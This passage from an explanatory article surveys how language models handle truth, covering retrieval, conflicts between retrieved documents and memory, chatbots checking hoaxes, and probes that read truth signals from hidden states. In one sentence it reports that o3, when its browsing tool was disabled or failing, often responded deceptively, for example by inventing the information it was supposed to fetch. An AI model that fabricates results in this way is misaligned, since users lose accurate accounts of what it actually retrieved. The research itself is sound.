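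Continued training on recent text can supply new facts. Lazaridou and colleagues found that it reduced the decline they had measured. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model had already learned. Further training may also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a version that other developers had trained further. The original declined to answer nearly all questions about events in 2025. The retrained version got at least partial credit on 47 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and scored zero on the rest. The researchers attributed its full marks to lucky guesses and marking errors.

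A more targeted method is to edit the weights that seem to produce a particular fact. If an engineer changes the model's answer about who is prime minister from "Keir Starmer" to "Andy Burnham", the model should also change its answer about who leads the Labour Party and stop naming Burnham as mayor of Greater Manchester, his previous post. It should still say that Starmer was prime minister in 2025. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often changed the chosen fact without changing others that follow from it. Also in 2024, Gupta and colleagues reported that long series of edits made models lose earlier edits and unrelated abilities, gradually at first and then abruptly.

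Editing which year a model treats as current is similarly difficult. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited eight models to shift the year implied by their verb tenses. They got that year to within six years of the target, but the year the models gave when asked hardly changed.

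## What retrieval adds and what it leaves to the model

A model trained before Andy Burnham took office can still name him as prime minister if software puts a recent news report in its input along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this method its name, usually shortened to RAG. Their system worked as follows:

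1. In advance, software cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a small neural network turned each passage into a list of numbers.
2. When a question arrived, a second network turned it into a list of the same length.
3. The software compared the question's list with those of the passages and fetched the closest matches (five or ten during training).
4. It attached each passage to the question, and a language model computed how probable an answer was given that passage.
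5. The system averaged these probabilities, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better.

As a formula, with the sum running over the fetched passages:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the system fetches two passages about *The Origin of Species*, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. If the model gives "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.4 with the second, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

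The weights measure how well each passage matches the question, and the formula has no term for whether a passage is true. A passage crediting the book to Wallace would match the question about as well as one crediting Darwin. Accuracy affects the weights indirectly, because training adjusted the question network to favour passages that led to the right answers on the training questions.

On real questions that people had typed into Google, the RAG system got 44.5% right, compared with 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison. That model had 11 billion weights, while the part of the RAG system that wrote the answers had only 400 million. Engineers could also update the system's information by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, without retraining.

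The model's own memory still mattered. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right. In another test, Lewis and colleagues tracked which passage the model drew on as it wrote about Ernest Hemingway. One passage dominated at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after the first word the influence evened out across passages, apparently because the model could finish the title from its weights.

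### Letting the model decide what to search for

In today's systems the model usually acts as an agent, writing its own searches and searching again if the results are not enough. One question in the search test by Cheng and colleagues asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. To reach the answer, *Grave of the Vampire*, a model has to identify the creator, look up his films and compare their dates. Models made between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question on average.

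The system also has to decide whether to search at all. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that first answers from memory and stops there if the model rates its answer above a threshold, for example 70 out of 100. Otherwise it searches trusted archives, then the open web. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim in it against what it found. If nothing passes, it returns an apology. A judge model preferred the pipeline's answers to those of the same small model working alone on every test set, with the highest rate, 83.7%, on questions about who held a post between two dates.

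Stopping early saves money, but it risks leaving stale answers uncorrected, because models tend to give them with their usual confidence. A model highly confident that Keir Starmer is prime minister would never search the archive, even if he had left office. Questions with false premises were also a persistent problem for the pipeline. Asked when Jane Austen wrote *Frankenstein*, a system might search for the novel, find 1818 and report the date without pointing out that Austen didn't write it. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching.

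### The same models with and without search

The closed-book and search parts of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the effect of search. But the search part comes close to a before-and-after comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers removed every question that model had answered correctly without search. With search, it answered 60.0% of the remaining questions correctly, though it might have answered a few of them correctly on a second try without search.

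Other comparisons use the same prompts for both conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of false claims in long answers about broad topics and in biographies of notable people. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions over three turns of conversation and cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then fetched the sources, in full where it could, and checked whether each one existed as described and supported the claim. The last four rows of the table give the *HalluHard* results for questions based on research papers.

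| Model | Error | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | False claims, broad topics | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3 | False claims, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | False claims, broad topics | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | False claims, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Faulty references | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claims the cited source does not support | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Faulty references | 38.6% | 7.0% |
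| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claims the cited source does not support | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search helped more with biographies than with broad topics, as one would expect if the errors come from facts that training text rarely repeats. It also removed most faulty references. Mistakes about what a source contains persisted more often, especially for GPT-5.2, partly because many research papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues observed that GPT retrieved research papers more often while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which may explain the gap between them.

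A true claim counts as an error if the cited source doesn't support it, and without search the models had to cite from memory, so the high figures in the last rows don't mean that most of the claims were false. Search did not always help. On coding questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's responses with an invented package or function rose slightly with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Models make more errors in ordinary use than on the biographies and broad topics in OpenAI's public tests. OpenAI tested models with browsing on, using prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Search tools can also fail. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases, for example by making up the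 information it was supposed to fetch. GPT-5 responded deceptively in 11%.

All the models in Cheng and colleagues' search test used the same search engine, yet their scores ranged from 60.0% to 83.8%, so much of the outcome depends on the model. How much a model could recall explains only some of this range. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% closed-book and 63.9% with search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Claude must have been better at something else, such as choosing searches or using the results.

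### When the document and the memory disagree

A search can return a false document, and the model may then have to choose between the document and what it learned in training. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Microscope* with trivia questions and six open models of 3 to 13 billion weights. They gave each model either no passage, a passage supporting the right answer, the same passage with a wrong answer substituted throughout, or an unrelated passage. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

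| Model | No passage | Correct | False | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% |

A false passage roughly halved the accuracy of the two larger models, so it must often have led them to answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right. Higher closed-book accuracy did not obviously protect a model. Gemma, which had the highest, kept 54% of it, while Qwen 2.5 3B, which had the lowest, kept 69%. An unrelated passage reduced Qwen's accuracy as much as a false one did.

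In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that models replaced a correct answer with a false one from a document more than 60% of the time. They were more likely to do so when they had given their original answer a low probability, and less likely when the document's version was wildly off. A model would therefore be more likely to repeat a slightly wrong drug dose than an absurd one. So a model's original answer does seem to affect whether it adopts a document's claim, but the document has a great deal of influence.

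Language models may defer to text even when they have better evidence. *HalluWorld* (2026) put a dozen models into small artificial environments, such as grid worlds and chess games, where the researchers knew exactly what was true. The models consistently favored testimony they came across there over what they had observed directly.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs inside the models that a passage was helping or misleading them. Their measure, slightly simplified, is

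score = reliance on the passage − λ × reliance on memory

Reliance on the passage is measured by how similar the hidden states of the answer's tokens are to those of the passage tokens that received the most attention. Reliance on memory is measured by how much the feed-forward layers, where much factual recall happens, change the model's prediction. The constant λ puts the two measures on the same scale.

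In the four models that could be tested this way, the score was higher with the correct passage than with the false version 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage only about 20% of the time. This figure could fall below 50% because ties counted as failures, and a model may well have stated the same confidence both times. So the models processed true and false passages differently, but usually didn't report higher confidence with the true ones.

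This difference resembles a truth signal, but it could equally arise because the false passage contradicts something the model has stored. In that case, it should disappear for facts the model never learned, which are the ones people most need to look up. The test also compares two versions of one passage, but someone who has just run a search doesn't have the corrected version.

A correct document is no guarantee either. Even with the right passage, the three models in the table got between 9% and 19% of the questions wrong. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, developed a way to find the words in an answer that have no basis in the supplied documents. They run the finished answer through an open model twice, once with the documents and once without, and subtract the hidden states for each token:

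Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents)

Adding the retrieved documents should change the hidden state of a word they support in a recognisable way, and should affect an invented word less. A classifier trained on these differences beat five other methods on two test sets. It made some allowance for evidence that reached a word through earlier parts of the answer. But it detects only departures from the documents. If a retrieved page credits Darwin's book to Wallace and the answer repeats this, the classifier will probably accept "Wallace" as well supported.

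### Asking chatbots about hoaxes

False documents are common on the open web, particularly while a rumour is spreading. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published the results of asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about fake images and false claims circulating online. It asked both before and after it had written about the claims. The timing matters because until someone investigates a rumour and publishes the result, a search may find little besides the rumour.

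Full Fact lists more than 20 mistakes that chatbots made before it wrote its articles. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II moon mission. ChatGPT and all three versions of Gemini mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one from May 2026.

In five of the six entries on the later list, a chatbot repeated an earlier mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described the Artemis image as real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, which looks more like an outdated answer.

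The second list is much shorter, which is what one would expect if published corrections help. The chatbots may also have benefited from other news coverage, or simply answered differently the second time. The remaining errors are hard to interpret as well. A chatbot may not have searched, may have missed the fact check, or may have found it and not used it, and many of the questions also required it to recognise what was in a picture. More suspicion would not have fixed everything, since Gemini 3.1 Pro twice dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. (The footage was real, but people were sharing it with a false caption.)

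Chatbots did better on more settled subjects. For its later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed their answers to 22 of them, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims around the more sensitive topics. Recurring faults included presenting old information as current and giving rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. A model could make either mistake using an accurate page if it overlooked when or where the page applied.

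### Who checks the source?

Suppose a search for the prime minister returns a 2025 article naming Keir Starmer, a 2026 article naming Andy Burnham and a hoax announcing the return of Boris Johnson. All three match the question. Choosing between them requires knowing that the newest report about an office usually supersedes older ones, that some publishers are more reliable than others, and perhaps that a former prime minister's sudden return would have been bigger news. A model learns most of this in training. Retrieval therefore shifts the problem of judging truth from the claim to the source. A model that could not tell plausible claims from implausible ones would gain little from a search that returned contradictory pages.

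The new problem is often easier, though. A single judgment that a publisher is careful covers thousands of its articles, including ones about events the model has never encountered. A model can compare dates without knowing who is prime minister. Agreement between several pages also helps if they didn't all copy the same mistake, which is why Reynolds insists on independent evidence.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they score these systems. OpenAI used o3 with web search to decide which claims in its public tests were false. For the ChatGPT prompts, it compared another grader with search against human checkers, and the two agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff had to judge the evidence themselves to assess the disagreements, and they concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the human checkers did.

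A defender of these systems can reply that people depend on sources just as much. Hardly anyone has checked for themselves that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan's Alice confirms it on Wikipedia, which means trusting Wikipedia's editors. If relying on other people's testimony prevented a system from tracking truth, most of what people know about geography, history and medicine would not track truth either. On this view, evaluators should assess the model, search engine and checking software as one system, since that is what the user consults.

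This seems right for deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answers, since a system that reliably finds and follows good sources is useful whatever is happening in its hidden states. But the comparison with Alice is also a reason not to treat the model as a mere reader of search results. Alice already knows a lot when she reads a page, so if it placed Burundi in South America, she would suspect vandalism before looking anything else up. Whether a language model can do the same depends on what it has learned about truth from text alone.

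## How a model can learn to separate true from false using text alone

Pretraining text doesn't label sentences as true or false, but models learn to distinguish them during training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested simple probes on sentences about classes of animals. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated true from false perfectly (AUROC 1.0). With random numbers in place of the model's weights, the same kinds of probe scored only 0.50 to 0.58. Pretraining only trains a model to predict text, so the distinction is presumably useful for prediction, or a by-product of something that is.

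### Reliable and unreliable authors

A model has to predict text by people who differ greatly in how often they are right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn about truth from these differences. They call each source of text an agent, and a group of similar agents a persona. The BBC and the New York Times share a formal style and many beliefs, so they would belong to one persona, and a conspiracy website would belong to another. If a model can work out from the first few sentences what kind of author is writing, it can better predict what comes next, even on a subject it has never seen that author discuss. (By "truthful" the researchers mean consistent with what most experts in a field agree on.)

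The hypothesis requires reliable authors to have something in common. If one author were right only about medicine and another only about history, and their styles were unrelated, a model could learn what each writes without grouping the true claims together.

To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 for a truthful author (addition) and 1 for an untruthful one (subtraction). In one version of the data, some authors were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each author was truthful about a different few operators. Probes were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully when it had been trained on the first version. The researchers also tested the model on an author who had been truthful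 about three operators, using a fourth operator that it had never seen that author use. The model favoured the true answer after training on the first version and the false answer after training on the second.

The model's hidden states also contained information about the answer it was not going to give. For the most truthful author, probes recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for answers to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the author. If large models do the same, a model that writes a falsehood may still have computed the truth. But the small models had an easier task, because every equation began with a token naming its author.

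The evidence from a real language model is weaker. The researchers gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early chat model, and trained probes to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe had a weighted F1 score of about 65%, where 100% is perfect. Because Alpaca had not yet produced an answer, the probe was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

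The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers' own ratings. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. These results would fit the idea that the training switched the model to a truthful persona it already had. It is also possible that the model learned to favor "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, the TruthfulQA fine-tuning raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

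Newer models distinguish between kinds of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting claims attributed to invented sources. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference.

### Do false statements cluster?

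A model may be able to learn this distinction without recognising authors. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) make a simpler assumption, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text states that the Moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to the next clause saying that the Earth is flat.

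As evidence, the paper cites MAVEN-FACT, a dataset in which annotators marked whether each event mentioned in a document happened. About 2.09% of the mentions analyzed were labeled "certain false". If these labels were scattered at random, the chance that two mentions in the same document both had one would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, roughly twice as high.

This is poor evidence for the hypothesis, because the label does not mean that the text is wrong. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-FACT* that the annotators used only the text and ignored what they knew about the world. One of their examples is a driver who braked but was "unable to stop in time". The stop did not happen, so it is labelled "certain false", although the sentence may be accurate. The documents come from the introductions of Wikipedia articles about battles, hurricanes and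 other major events (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. The figures therefore show that Wikipedia's mentions of things that did not happen cluster together. False claims may well cluster too, since someone who believes one conspiracy theory often believes others, but the dataset does not measure that.

### What a model gains by inferring truth

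The hypothesis still lets researchers calculate how much a truth signal would help with prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues invented a miniature language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are right, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise, both are random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

Suppose a model has memorised the right attributes and has to predict the last token. Its loss, measured in bits, is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it knows that the text is true, it can predict "Tokyo" with certainty, at no cost. If it knows that the text is false, it can only spread its probability over all A attributes, at a cost of log₂ A bits. On average:

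loss when the model knows = (1 − ρ) log₂ A

A model that does not know whether the text is true has to hedge, giving "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ and dividing the rest among all the attributes. When A is large, this gives

loss when it does not know ≈ (1 − ρ) log₂ A + H₂(ρ)

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). So H₂(ρ) is what the model gains by inferring whether the text is true. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.80 bits for a model that knows and 2.52 for one that does not, a gain of 0.72 bits.

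The gain peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are true (ρ = 0.5). It falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and to zero at ρ = 1, so training a model on nothing but true statements would not reward it for distinguishing them from false ones.

### Comparing what it recalls with what it reads

The first attribute appears before the model has to predict the second, so the model can use it to infer whether the text is true. If the model has learned "Paris" for France and the text gives "Paris", the text is almost certainly true. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers can learn to make this comparison by cancellation.

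During training, the model learns to add the right attribute whenever it attends to a subject, and to subtract the subject itself. When it attends to an attribute it does the reverse, adding the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting the attribute. If all these contributions have a strength of 1, the sums are as follows:

| Text so far | Added for the subject | Added for the attribute | Total |
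|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France Rome | Paris − France | Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |

A true pair cancels out, but a false pair leaves a remainder. This cancellation alone does not produce a truth direction, because the remainder points in a different direction for each false pair. For example, "France Rome" leaves a different set of countries and capitals than "Japan Lima" does. A linear boundary in the space of hidden states provably cannot separate all the true pairs from all the false ones.

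The next step, normalisation, solves this by rescaling every hidden state to a standard length. After a false pair, the remainder takes up part of that length, so the other components shrink. One of these marks the token's position and is the same in every text. It is therefore larger after a true pair than after a false one, and a probe can detect the difference along a single direction.

Normalisation also changes the prediction. After a true pair, the component that favours "Tokyo" for Japan is relatively large, so the model predicts "Tokyo" confidently. After a false pair, that component is smaller, so the model spreads its probability more widely.

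In this idealised version, the researchers fixed the attention so that it weighted every token so far equally. They then trained every part of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of training texts, it had memorised the facts and confidently predicted the right attribute even in false texts. A truth signal appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, and at about the same time the model became less confident of the right attribute in false texts.

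The delay makes sense because the model cannot compare what it reads with what it recalls until it has learned some facts, and at ρ = 0.99 the comparison reduces the loss by only 0.08 bits. Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the signal further but did not prevent it. At ρ = 1 the signal never appeared in the models that learned their own attention, probably because they learned to attend only to the current subject. It did appear at ρ = 1 in the idealised version, because the fixed attention always included the first pair.

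### From the small model to large ones

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in somewhat larger models trained on English sentences, such as statements about where people worked. Each text contained two sentences that were either both true or both false. By the end of training, the last layer separated the true texts from the false ones almost perfectly. But each model saw only one type of fact, so the experiment does not show that a signal learned from statements about workplaces would also work for statements about birthplaces.

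They also tested two models that other developers had pretrained on ordinary text. In Llama 3 8B, they measured the probability of the right word at the end of a sentence about which language someone speaks. It was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the hypothesis predicts. They then computed the difference between the model's average hidden states for true and false sentences, and added three times this difference to the hidden states at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the right word, even after false sentences. The model therefore seems to use this difference, at least for this type of fact.

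Researchers compared how memory and the truth signal grew in Pythia 6.9B, an older open model whose developers released copies from different points in training. The probe's task was to predict whether the statements before the last one were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
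| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two grew together, without the long delay seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their small model is therefore one example of how prediction can produce a truth signal, and large models may well produce it differently.

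A truth signal also strengthens during training in OLMo 3, a newer family of open models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on copies of the 7B model from different stages of pretraining, using a million labelled examples. The probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. In the 32B version, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072.

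### Problems solved both correctly and wrongly

A model may be able to separate true from false without favouring the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether next-word prediction favours correct answers when the training text gives correct and wrong ones equally often. The main training data contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, in the same format and style, so neither could indicate which solution was correct.

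In some runs the errors were random. For example, a wrong simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x might contain a mistake in the last step and give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In other runs, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) always became 6x + 5.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This overstates the preference when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and that there are ten ways to go wrong. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model is just copying the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities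 of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors)

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% however many forms the errors take. The table compares the two measures.

| Weights | Random errors: correct solution wins the comparison | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
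| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest of these models preferred the correct solution, and by much less than the usual test suggests. Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, so their low shares do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million weights scored only 64.1% even though its training data contained no errors. On a second set of training data, where each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution, models with 12 million or more weights preferred correct solutions, and the share reached 59.4% at 86 million.

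When the false rule was consistent, none of the models preferred the correct solution more often than the wrong one. They preferred it in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter texts tend to get more probability. When the two solutions were equally long, models preferred the correct one in 46.7% to 49.3% of pairs. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, models usually preferred the wrong solution. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong.

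### Why random errors lose

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model can store a correct rule compactly, but it has to memorise random errors one by one, so learning to predict well should favour the rule. A consistent false rule is just as compact as the correct one, which would explain why the false rule survived.

If this were right, more complicated systems of errors would lose more probability. In one test, the wrong solutions followed two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, instead of one. The correct solution then won 79% of comparisons, up from 47%, but its share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another test, a single false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million weights, longer tables again helped the correct solution against the one wrong solution in the training data, but its share against all possible errors was lower with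 64 numbers (51.3%) than with one (55.6%). Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that these experiments demonstrate compression as the cause, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated them.

Predictability seems to matter more. In further experiments, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct solution had a share of 54.5% to 56.8% when the form of the error was random. When the form depended on a digit in the problem, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The drop may reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic, so it does not show that the models favored the error. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the particular error used in training, the correct solution still got most of the probability, about 65% in the model with 474 million weights.

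One result does not fit the pattern. The table with one number is a consistent false rule that always adds the same amount to the first multiplication, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One difference is that this rule leaves the rest of each derivation correct.

### When a falsehood is consistent

In Ravfogel and colleagues' miniature language, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject, and the false attributes are random. Suppose instead that the false texts always gave the capital of the next country in the alphabet. A model could memorise both lists of capitals. Identifying which list a text used would still reduce its prediction loss by H₂(ρ) bits, because otherwise it would have to split its probability between two answers. Its hidden states might then separate the two lists as clearly as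 they separate true from false. But if both lists were equally common, nothing in the texts would indicate which one was true.

Ordinary text offers more clues than this. Astrology is fairly consistent, but astrologers and astronomers write differently, so a model could learn to tell them apart, as Joshi and colleagues propose. A consistent falsehood may also conflict with facts from elsewhere, as a flat Earth does with time zones. Krestnikov's results hint that such conflicts help. When Krestnikov added chained verification to the problems, the correct solution won more comparisons against a consistent false rule, although there is no measurement of its share in that case.

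These clues help only if the training text contains them. If a model trained on the library that credits Darwin's book to Wallace compared each sentence with what it recalled, it would mark as false any sentence that correctly names Darwin as the author.

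## Reading truth from a model's hidden states

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed four ways of finding a truth signal in a model's hidden states. They trained classifiers on labelled statements, searched for a signal without labels, compared the average hidden states for true and false statements, and pushed the hidden states in a "truthful" direction to see whether the model's answers improved. Most of this work used small open models that are now several generations old.

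### Training a classifier on labelled statements

To test whether a model registers the truth of a sentence, which would help it predict the next one, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics they took true facts from a table and made false ones by borrowing a value from another row, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34 instead of 1. They ran each statement through one of two open models from Meta, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden state h at the end. Their probe then computed

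P(true) = sigmoid(w · f(h) + b)

Here f is a small three-layer network, w and b are numbers set by training, and the sigmoid function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. (A linear probe leaves out f and takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h.) They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

With Llama 2 7B, the probes classified 83% of the statements correctly on average at the best layer, with accuracy ranging from 69% for statements about elements to 92% for those about cities. With OPT they reached 71%. When prompted with a few labelled examples, OPT itself classified only 54% correctly. A probe of the same design also got 54% when it used hidden states from BERT, an older and smaller model, so the wording of the statements did not reveal which were true.

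The probe's scores also differed from the probabilities OPT gave the same sentences. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", partly because a shorter sentence has fewer tokens to predict, but the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so it may write a false sentence even if it can register that the sentence is false. In one of their examples, a model describes the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine as being in "the republic of", a common phrase in descriptions of African countries. Morocco is a kingdom, so no correct ending is left, and the model adds "Niger". A truth signal at the end of the sentence would come too late to prevent this error.

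The probes did worse on sentences that OPT had generated. On 245 of these, accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although only 49% were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased the best accuracy to 71%, but finding that cut-off required labelled examples of the new material. The researchers suspected that the probe might be classifying any plausible-sounding sentence as true.

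### Searching without labels

People can label only the statements whose truth they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this limit by using logic instead of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Write each yes-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is right.
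2. Record the model's hidden state at the end of each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, choosing its weights to make the loss below as small as possible.
5. Answer "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

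loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small only when one of them is close to zero. Without the confidence loss, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 every time. The table shows the loss of four possible probes on the question about cats.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
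|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last probe classifies the claim that cats are mammals as false and has the same loss as the one above it. The method separates answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups and kept the more accurate one, so a probe could never score below 50%.

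Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its hidden states scored 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This suggests that the hidden states still carried the right answers when the model's output was wrong. However, CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model tested that was built purely to predict the next token.

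### Anything can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let a probe give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. For an even question the loss is

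[1 − (1 − 0)]² + [min(1, 0)]² = 0

and it is also zero for an odd one. No probe can do better than that, including one that detects truth perfectly.

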